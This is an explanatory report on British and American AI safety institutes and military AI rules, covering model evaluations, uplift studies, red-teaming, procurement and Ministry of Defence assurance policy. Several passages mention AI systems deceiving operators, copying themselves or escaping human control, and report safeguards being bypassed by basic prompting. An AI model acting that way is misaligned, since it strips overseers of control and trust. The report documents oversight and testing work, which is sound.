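# National AI safety institutes and military AI policy

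## What AI safety institutes do and how military AI rules are made

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States and several other countries have since set up their own. The institutes work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. They look for a few dangers, including help with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, and behaviour that escapes human control.

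Armed forces want to use the same models to read intelligence, plan operations and pick out targets. Presidents, defence ministries and contract officers write the rules for those uses, mostly without the institutes. To follow a dispute about military AI, it helps to know who tested the system, who decided to use it and who could have stopped that use, because these are usually different institutions.

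### Two chains of authority

Civilian AI safety institutes start in a science or commerce ministry. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between developers, governments and the public. Ministers argued that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute advises ministers and developers, but ministers did not give it a regulator's powers, and it is not responsible for a company's decision to release a model.

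In the United States, the Secretary of Commerce oversees the institute through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. It too depends on developers' cooperation.

Military AI policy passes down a chain of command from the head of government to military commanders. Most of this chain appears in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump orders the head of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government now also calls the Department of War) to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days. He also gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that staff quickly get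 the newest models from several vendors. The Pentagon writes the directive, buys the systems and trains people to use them. Commanders decide how to use the systems in operations and answer to their superiors for those decisions. Subordinates must obey the orders they receive at each step, whereas developers can ignore a safety institute's advice.

The civilian and military chains of authority meet in a few places. NIST announced one of them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), brings together experts from Commerce, the Pentagon, the Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cyber agency. Its members share what they know about dangerous abilities in AI models, but this does not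 give Commerce a say in what the Pentagon does with a model.

### How an evaluation works

Evaluators first choose which danger to test for. Many of the relevant abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, a model that can help a chemist fix a failed reaction can also help a poisoner. When UK AISI described its methods in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), its work on misuse covered chemical and biological capabilities and offensive cyber. It could not test every model, so it selected models by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

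Specialists then design tasks that test models for the danger. For an early cyber study, the security firm Trail of Bits divided an attack into stages and each stage into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting stolen data out. UK AISI's researchers asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such question sets are broad but shallow. Agent tasks test a model in more depth by giving it tools, such as a web browser, and requiring it to carry a plan through.

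AISI (2024) gave separate scores for whether the model complies with a harmful request, whether its answer is correct, and whether it completes the task. Compliance and correctness need separate scores because a model can agree to help and then get the chemistry wrong. A language model did some of the scoring, and staff checked its scores against those of human graders on a sample.

Evaluators also want to test models with safeguards on and off. With safeguards on, the work is largely red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. When UK AISI tried this with the firm Faculty AI in 2023, basic prompting bypassed the safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. With safeguards off, testers see what the model could do for someone who had already bypassed them. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding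 Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose.

A model's score means little unless it is compared with what people can do without the model. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model over existing tools, such as a web search. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* likens AISI's uplift studies to randomised controlled trials. Novices or computing undergraduates use AI on a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure whether it helps them. The Trail of Bits study instead compared the models' performance with that of experts. It had no baseline of people working without a model, so it could suggest uplift but not measure it. In AISI's 2023 research, models and web search often gave people much the same information. The models were better at coaching someone through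 a problem, but they were wrong often enough that they might have set some novices back. Those models are long obsolete, and by spring 2026 AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

The last step is the report, and the public may see little of it. The developer gets feedback, ideally early enough to act on. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the aim as finding and fixing vulnerabilities before systems are widely used. UK AISI publishes selected results but keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI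 safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). UK AISI will not call a model safe, and it has said that its tests are not "government safety certificates". A clean result means only that the testers did not find the ability they were looking for with the tasks and time they had.

### Four instruments and who can enforce them

Governments have four main ways of putting a rule about AI on paper, and the differences between them decide most arguments about enforcement.

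A statute binds everyone it covers, including companies and officials. Prosecutors, regulators or injured parties can take a breach to court, which can impose a penalty or order the conduct to stop. Existing criminal law covers people who use AI to break into computers, and in Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president told the Attorney General to prioritize such cases. Federal law does not require AI models to be tested before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* cites only proposed legislation that would require such testing, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

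An executive order or directive binds the people who work under whoever signed it. Executive Order 14409, for example, gives commands only to officials, not to AI companies. Superiors enforce these documents, if necessary by disciplining or dismissing subordinates. Outsiders cannot enforce the order or NSPM-11, because both end with a clause stating that they create no right enforceable against the government. A president can also cancel what another president signed, and NSPM-11 itself rescinded an earlier national security memorandum. A directive can also let senior officials grant exceptions. Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the Pentagon's second-in-command can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

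Contracts bind only the parties who sign them. If one side breaks the terms, the other can seek damages or end the deal. The US government can terminate a contract "for default", when the supplier has failed to perform, or "for convenience", when the government no longer wants it. NSPM-11 directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and waivers can last no more than a year. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without government approval. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expect the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. A vendor can try to write limits on military use into the same contract. If it succeeds,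 the vendor can enforce those limits, but a civilian injured in a strike cannot, because the civilian is not a party to the contract.

Cooperation under a voluntary agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer give the government access to its most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. A company that declines to take part breaks no law, though the government can complain or take its business elsewhere. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has kept its word. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. The Congressional Research Service similarly criticised NIST's earlier agreements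 with Anthropic and OpenAI for providing no public transparency and leaving out other frontier companies. Still, voluntary access had allowed the US institute to complete more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Much of the argument over military AI depends on the distinction between autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses data and proposes options, and a person decides.

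*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes where autonomous weapons and decision-support software fit in a simplified targeting cycle. A force sets its objectives, then lists targets and chooses the means of attack, then carries out the mission, then assesses the damage. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission itself, but decision-support software can be used at any stage to flag information, predict an enemy's movements or recommend an action.

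Autonomous weapons do not need AI, and some classifications include landmines. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says autonomous weapons are now used mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, but that militaries have begun to loosen those limits.

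An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher can fire at once. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, nothing happens until a person acts on it, which is safer provided the person really checks. Blanchard and Bruun worry that automation bias, the human habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, can turn that person into a passive approver. If an officer approves every recommendation within a few seconds, the system behaves much like an autonomous one, even though the officer is formally in charge.

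Regulation still depends on a system's formal category. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but excludes non-weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets may fall outside it. According to Just Security, it is equally unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan operations and offer commanders courses of action.

### One model on both chains

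The developer of an imaginary frontier model called Larch has a voluntary agreement with an institute and gives it two versions of the model, one with its usual refusals and one without. Government chemists write tasks about acquiring and making toxic agents. Novices attempt harmless stand-ins for those tasks, half of them with Larch and half with a search engine. The version without refusals gives real uplift, and red-teamers need three days to get as much help from the ordinary version. The institute briefs ministers and informs the developer, which fixes the weakness. The developer then releases Larch, which it can do without anyone's permission.

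A year later an army buys Larch through a defence contractor. Larch is now part of software that uses drone video, intercepted messages and old target files to propose buildings to strike. An officer accepts or rejects each proposal, so the software is decision support.

The institute's chemists tested whether Larch had dangerous chemical knowledge. They did not measure what the army needs to know, which is how many of the buildings Larch proposes are really something else and whether it detects that a file is out of date.

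Wartime attackers also use different methods from those in the institute's red-teaming, where the attacker typed inputs into the system. In a war, an attacker can set out decoys in front of the system's camera or tamper with data before it reaches the system. AI systems are especially prone to fail under that kind of deception, according to the ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain*.

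An uplift study measures whether a novice gets further with AI help, but not whether a tired officer with a minute to spare will overrule a confident recommendation. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) describes how time pressure feeds over-reliance. It also describes how one system's error can cascade when several systems contribute to the same decision, a problem that testing Larch by itself would miss.

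The army may not be running the version that the institute tested, because NSPM-11 permits American agencies to deploy customised commercial models. A model that declines to discuss killing people is of little use for targeting, so the refusals that held out for three days could be the first thing an agency removes.

No test of the model can settle whether a particular strike is lawful. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC insisted that the people who plan and carry out an attack must judge its lawfulness themselves. It also accepted that decision-support tools may reduce civilian harm if people design and use them well. Finding out whether Larch reduces civilian harm would require trials of the actual software with the soldiers who will use it.

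If the army is American, the Pentagon is responsible for such trials. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to undergo a legal review and realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, but Larch's software may not count as a weapon system. NSPM-11 calls for standard methods of testing national-security AI. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the NSA, are to submit these methods to White House advisers. The memorandum is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI.

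If Larch began proposing the wrong buildings, the institute would have no power to withdraw it, and the contract terms that NSPM-11 calls for would prevent the developer from switching it off. The officer at the screen could reject individual proposals, but the commander, or someone higher in the same chain of command, would decide whether to stop using the software.

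## The UK AI Security Institute and its ties to defence

The UK AI Security Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. The government gave the taskforce £100 million to research the safety of advanced models, find uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. In November 2023 ministers divided this work. The researchers became the core of the new institute, under the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, and the rest of the work stayed with policy staff in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

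The UK government wrote in the founding paper that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers expected the first evaluations to cover four areas. Evaluators would test models for dual-use abilities, including in chemistry, biology, cybercrime and acquiring weapons, and for societal impacts, including biased answers, discrimination, psychological harm and effects on democracy. They would also attack models' safeguards and look for abilities that could help a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. According to the paper, the institute was already drawing on specialists from defence and national security, so this tie predates the addition of "security" to its name.

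### The renaming in Munich

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He explained the change in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and ten days later in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). The table compares the subjects ministers gave the institute in 2023 with those in the 2025 announcements.

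| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, among dual-use abilities | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, among dual-use abilities | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not mentioned | Yes, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes, among societal impacts | No |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes |

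Kyle listed weapons and cyberattacks first, but the institute had worked on both from the start. His main addition was crime. He removed bias, leaving it to other DSIT programmes, and some critics regretted the narrower scope. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that he had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

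Kyle told Parliament that the new name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which ministers planned tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and suggested that the institute might build tools to find bias in training data. His claim that the institute's work would not change much is better supported. UK AISI still evaluates models and does safety research, and it has kept some of its interest in AI's effects on society. Its website features a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people.

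### What the partners do

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's science organisation and the institute's most direct link to the armed forces. According to Kyle, the institute's scientists work closely with Dstl to assess the dual-use scientific abilities of advanced AI. A model's answer about a toxic agent may convince a general chemist but contain errors that only a weapons specialist would notice.

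The institute draws on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cyber security. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the two bodies began working in autumn 2026 on how the government should respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

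The institute runs the criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office. Kyle's department named AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as one of the team's first subjects, and asked it to explore ways of stopping abusers from using the technology. The government was also making it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images.

The fourth partner Kyle named was the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a government-backed research partnership. He said the institute would work alongside it but did not explain who would do what.

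These partners help the institute work out what a criminal, a hostile state or an uncontrolled model could do to people in Britain. None of the arrangements Kyle described involves checking the software that British forces themselves use.

### Powers and money

According to its website, the AI Security Institute is a directorate of DSIT, so its staff answer to the technology secretary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. They think highly of the institute and credit its pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but they warn that its way of working, which depends on early access to the best models, has come under threat.

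Ministers have so far relied on persuasion. In October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, and said the government would legislate where necessary. The government is considering whether to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. It is also considering how to get near misses reported. The bill would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend those rules to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties would fall mainly on service operators, and a duty to report incidents does not include a right to test models before release.

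The institute's budget is hard to determine. In 2023 ministers promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the latest figure, £500 million of new Budget money to be shared between tests of frontier models, AI-based cyber defences, and security for schools, hospitals and local councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of either sum was for the institute.

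### What the institute published in 2026

One of the institute's 2026 evaluations measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber ability. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards, because its developer publishes the parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and can block abusive customers.

The institute tested leading open and closed models and, for each open model, worked out how much earlier closed models with about the same performance had been released. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

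That gap is roughly how much warning cyber defenders get between a new ability appearing in a product its developer can police and becoming available to everyone. It also limits what the institute can achieve by working with the leading closed developers, because fixing a weakness in their safeguards does nothing about an open model that catches up half a year later. The result covers only cyber skills, and open models may be further behind or closer in chemistry.

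On 30 November the institute released its most prominent publication of the year, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), signed by its two directors. According to extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought this had brought self-improvement without human involvement a lot closer in recent months.

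Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, and he quoted from it to a parliamentary committee the same day. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also gave the institute the new task of publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute has considerable influence for a body without legal powers, although the companies can still decline the independent evaluations that Burnham offered them.

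### The separate rules for British forces

The Ministry of Defence set out its approach to military AI more than a year before the institute existed. In June 2022 it published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a civilian government team working on data and AI ethics, developed the policy's ethical principles in partnership with the ministry (*Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence*, 2022).

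There are five principles. Staff must consider an AI system's effects on everyone it touches (human-centricity). They must establish who is responsible for it and how they control it (responsibility), and make sure the relevant people understand it well enough (understanding). They must take steps against unexpected bias and harm (bias and harm mitigation), and be able to show the system is reliable, robust and secure (reliability). Every military AI project must therefore examine bias, which the civilian institute no longer studies.

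These principles are too general to tell a project team what to do in practice. The detail is in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), an internal rulebook for the whole of defence. The UK Ministry of Defence had issued it to staff by the spring of 2024, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The ministry published the first part that November as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). This part uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

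Besides weapons, JSP 936 covers software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, tools that propose courses of action or mission tactics, and language models in personnel departments. It excludes public search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of office assistants. The British rules plainly cover programs that only recommend targets, which may fall outside the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

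The ministry has not drawn up a list of forbidden systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to carry out ethically but thinks it much more likely that a team following the process can make a system acceptable. The test is "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry does not require a person to approve each action a system takes. In some settings, the people in control may be those who limited where and for how long the system could operate.

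### Who signs off a system

Suppose the army that bought Larch, the imaginary model in the earlier targeting example, is British. Its project team must take legal advice at the start and carry out an ethical risk assessment, which combines the likely impact of each risk with its probability. The result is a rating of minor, moderate, major, severe or critical.

The rating determines who must approve the project. The Army can handle minor and moderate risks itself or delegate them to its ordinary business processes. Major risks go to a body that oversees all of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. A cheap project can therefore need a minister's approval even if its cost alone would not require it.

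Targeting software also counts as AI in "kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force. The ministry gives special attention to this category and to novel and contentious uses. When the ethical risk is high enough to require approval at the top of the department, the team must refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the ministry's AI policy.

JSP 936 bases the level of approval on the team's rating of residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards are in place and working as intended. Larch's team could count the officer at the screen as a safeguard and rate the risk as moderate. If that officer accepts every proposal within seconds, the true risk is higher, and the project should have gone to someone more senior. The ministry's guidance on making these ratings is in the second part of JSP 936, which is not generally available, so outsiders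 cannot check how the guidance separates moderate risk from major.

### The paperwork and the tests

The team must identify everyone Larch could affect, explicitly including the targets of military action. For each agreed use, it must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. It must analyse the hazards AI introduces and define the conditions in which the system is meant to work (its operational design domain). A model must come with information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. If the risk is major or higher, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

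Larch is particularly difficult because the army did not build it. The team must assure and document the origin of all training and testing data, but the developer of a frontier model may not want to reveal that much. If a supplier builds on someone else's software, the ministry requires a compelling argument that this has not undermined confidence in the result. If Larch is foreign, a senior officer must also be satisfied that it meets British policy. JSP 936 allows for a team being unable to comply with a requirement, but the team must then assess and manage the additional risk.

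These tests address the army's question more directly than the institute's do. The team must show how the system performs across its intended conditions, including realistic edge cases, and that it behaves safely outside them. A separate group must verify a machine-learning model using data that the developers did not train it on. Security analysts must consider an enemy who feeds the system misleading inputs or tampers with its training data. If the army moves the software to different computers or sensors, it must analyse what has changed. Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use.

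Each of the ministry's main organisations also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Army and Royal Navy to Dstl and the maker of Britain's nuclear warheads. These officers make sure their organisation has the right procedures, but they do not test or certify systems. Once a year the organisations send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary statements of ethical assurance, which must be based on evidence that an auditor could check. This process is meant to give ministers a basis for assuring Parliament.

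### What happens when a system breaks the rules

If a system is causing severe harm, or significant harm is imminent, staff must safely halt its development or deployment until they can manage the risk. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable limits, including ethical ones, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. These rules are firmer than any the civilian institute can impose on a developer. But the ministry does not specify who must give the order, so in practice whoever owns the risk or commands the operation would have to decide.

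JSP 936 is the ministry's own policy, not a statute, and sets no penalties. Managers and commanders deal with breaches unless the conduct also breaks the law. Existing law, including the law of armed conflict, still applies in full. Staff with ethical concerns can use internal reporting procedures, and where AI may affect people's well-being, the ministry must point them to ways to seek redress. The public version of JSP 936 leaves out direct references to many of the internal policies involved, so it is hard for outsiders to see how a complaint would proceed.

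There is little evidence of how often any of this happens. In its report on the first year, the UK Ministry of Defence gave no figures for systems that it had rejected, sent to ministers or withdrawn. It called its work on responsible AI "formative". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI. Every senior officer's statement described a need for more qualified staff, and organisations wanted more consistent contract terms. Because the report is the ministry's summary of what its own officers told it, it is better evidence for the shortages they admitted to than for its claim that governance has kept pace with the use of AI.

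### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for review about now. It does not appear to have published a revision. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, still treats that version as the British standard, as does *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief by Di Cooke for the Washington think tank CSIS.

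The processes for applying the rules have changed. Cooke describes an assurance framework from the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub. The framework gives teams a standard form for describing a model, a method for assessing risk and a set of questions to answer. The ministry has also launched the AI Model Arena, where it tests models in realistic missions with varied and hostile inputs. The arena is still a pilot, and there is no set process for using its results to monitor systems after delivery.

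Since April 2026, the ministry has been able to buy software and AI through a three-month procurement route. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of six and a half years to award. The ministry has also signed up 26 suppliers to provide AI decision support for ASGARD, an army programme. Cooke argues that standard defence contracts do not yet cover training data or model weights, and that monitoring after delivery will lapse unless contracts fund it. Buyers have little time to discover either problem during a three-month purchase.

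### Whether the institute has a formal part

No public record shows that the UK AI Security Institute has a formal role in approving, testing or stopping a British military AI system. The Ministry of Defence does not mention the institute in JSP 936 or in its report on the first year. The ministry's approval levels run from project teams to senior officials and ministers, and do not include DSIT, the institute's parent department.

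Cooke proposes only a supporting role for the institute, which would help train the ministry's buyers and work with the Defence AI Centre to classify what different systems can do. Under her plan, the Defence AI Centre would still run the Model Arena, and Dstl would provide secure facilities.

Dstl is the one organisation that clearly both helps the institute to assess frontier models and has to follow JSP 936. Its scientists may well carry lessons between the institute's work and defence work. But if the institute found a serious weakness in Larch, JSP 936 would not require the army's project team to ask about it before buying the model. The closest requirement is that the team review the latest government and commercial standards and guidance and consider whether they apply. The institute's findings could reach the armed forces that way if it published them, most obviously in the standards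 that Burnham has asked it for.

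## The US institute in the Commerce Department and the NSA's new testing role

The American institute has closer formal ties to the armed forces than the British one. Since November 2024 it has chaired a taskforce that includes the Pentagon and the NSA. But in June 2026, when President Trump ordered officials to assess the cyber abilities of new commercial models, he gave the deciding role to the NSA's director and only an advisory role to the Commerce Department, which houses the institute.

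### Three names in three years

The Biden administration launched the institute in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Much of its early work was guidance for the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up around early 2024 to help it develop guidelines and standards, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not. That year the institute also made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and President Biden gave it further tasks in a memorandum on AI and national security.

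Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 (Ropes & Gray, 2026). By February, reports of layoffs at NIST had put the institute's future in doubt. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

In June 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name but keeping the testing work. His department wanted to "identify vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", according to the announcement quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main federal contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

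CAISI soon examined a foreign system, the Chinese model DeepSeek, and concluded that it underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Cost efficiency has little to do with danger, but it matters to officials who want to know whether American products are ahead of Chinese ones. NIST now lists understanding international AI competition among the purposes of its agreements with developers.

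The third name followed from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order was meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, but Trump uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) that the order covers operations across the executive branch. By the next day NIST had retitled its general AI page, which dates from 2017, "Super intelligence". By late October CAISI had added the words to its own name, becoming CAISSI.

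Nothing public suggests that the institute's tasks changed with its name this time. NIST's retitled page still describes research, testing, guidelines and best practices. The important changes in 2026 were to the institute's leadership, its freedom to publish and its relationship with the White House.

### Leadership, money and publication

Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to the same report. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

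The US institute's budget is small, though published figures differ. The Associated Press put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a policy paper that argues for compulsory testing, gives a figure of $15 million and calls even that too little to assess models reliably.

The institute exists through decisions by the Secretary of Commerce and has no statute of its own. Lutnick could therefore redirect it with an announcement, and a later secretary could redirect it again or close it.

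In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House said in early August that the main part of that work was finished. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and in November the institute was still not publishing them.

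By then officials had also asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press on condition of anonymity. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders would struggle to check for such interference if officials release none of the findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

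### The TRAINS taskforce

The TRAINS taskforce is the institute's formal link with the military. The institute chairs it, and the founding members included two parts of the Pentagon, the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the latter of which worked on bringing AI into the armed forces. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). By May 2026 members came from more than ten agencies.

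Like Dstl in Britain, the members supply specialist knowledge that the institute's testers lack. NIST expects members to lend the taskforce their expertise and facilities, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

The taskforce covers "conventional military capabilities" as well as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers. NIST presents the work partly as a way to stop adversaries from misusing American technology, so the obvious test is how much a model would help a hostile army. But if that test showed that a model was good at planning an air raid, the Pentagon could treat the result both as a warning about its enemies and as a reason to buy the model.

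Very little of the taskforce's output is public. When NIST updated its announcement in May 2026, it mentioned the new members but no finished assessment or benchmark. The Pentagon's AI office has also become harder to follow. It is now called the Super Intelligence Office, and experts have urged the Pentagon to publish more about it, as the office's predecessor did, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

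### The agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, and that a spokesperson told Axios these were still in effect. Together, the agreements covered five of the largest American developers, including xAI, which had stayed out of the institute's standards work two years earlier.

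Under the agreements, evaluators can test a model before and after its public release. Testing after release matters because users find new ways around a model's safeguards, and developers give models new tools. CAISI can also share information with developers and do research with them.

The agreements support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use questions and reference answers that would be dangerous to publish. Staff from other agencies can take part and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. A Pentagon specialist could therefore work with a version of a commercial model without safeguards, months before the armed forces consider buying the finished product. Neither CAISI's announcement nor the Pentagon's public rules require that specialist's findings to reach the people who later buy the product.

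CAISI can't block a release under these agreements, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) states that the center has no authority to restrict models. If a test goes badly, its staff can tell the developer and other parts of the government, which may have their own powers.

Industry groups welcomed the deals. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called CAISI the right home in government for evaluation and for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". The alliance's members have an interest in a single federal body that advises them but can't give them orders. Still, the deals give testers access to models that no law requires companies to hand over.

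### The DualChem benchmark

While CAISSI was publishing no reports of its own, its partner Scale AI released a test made with its help in October 2026. Scale builds tests for AI models, and this one, called DualChem, is a set of 600 chemistry questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale and the institute had announced a research and development agreement in February 2025, and when Scale asked which area of national security to start with, the government chose chemistry.

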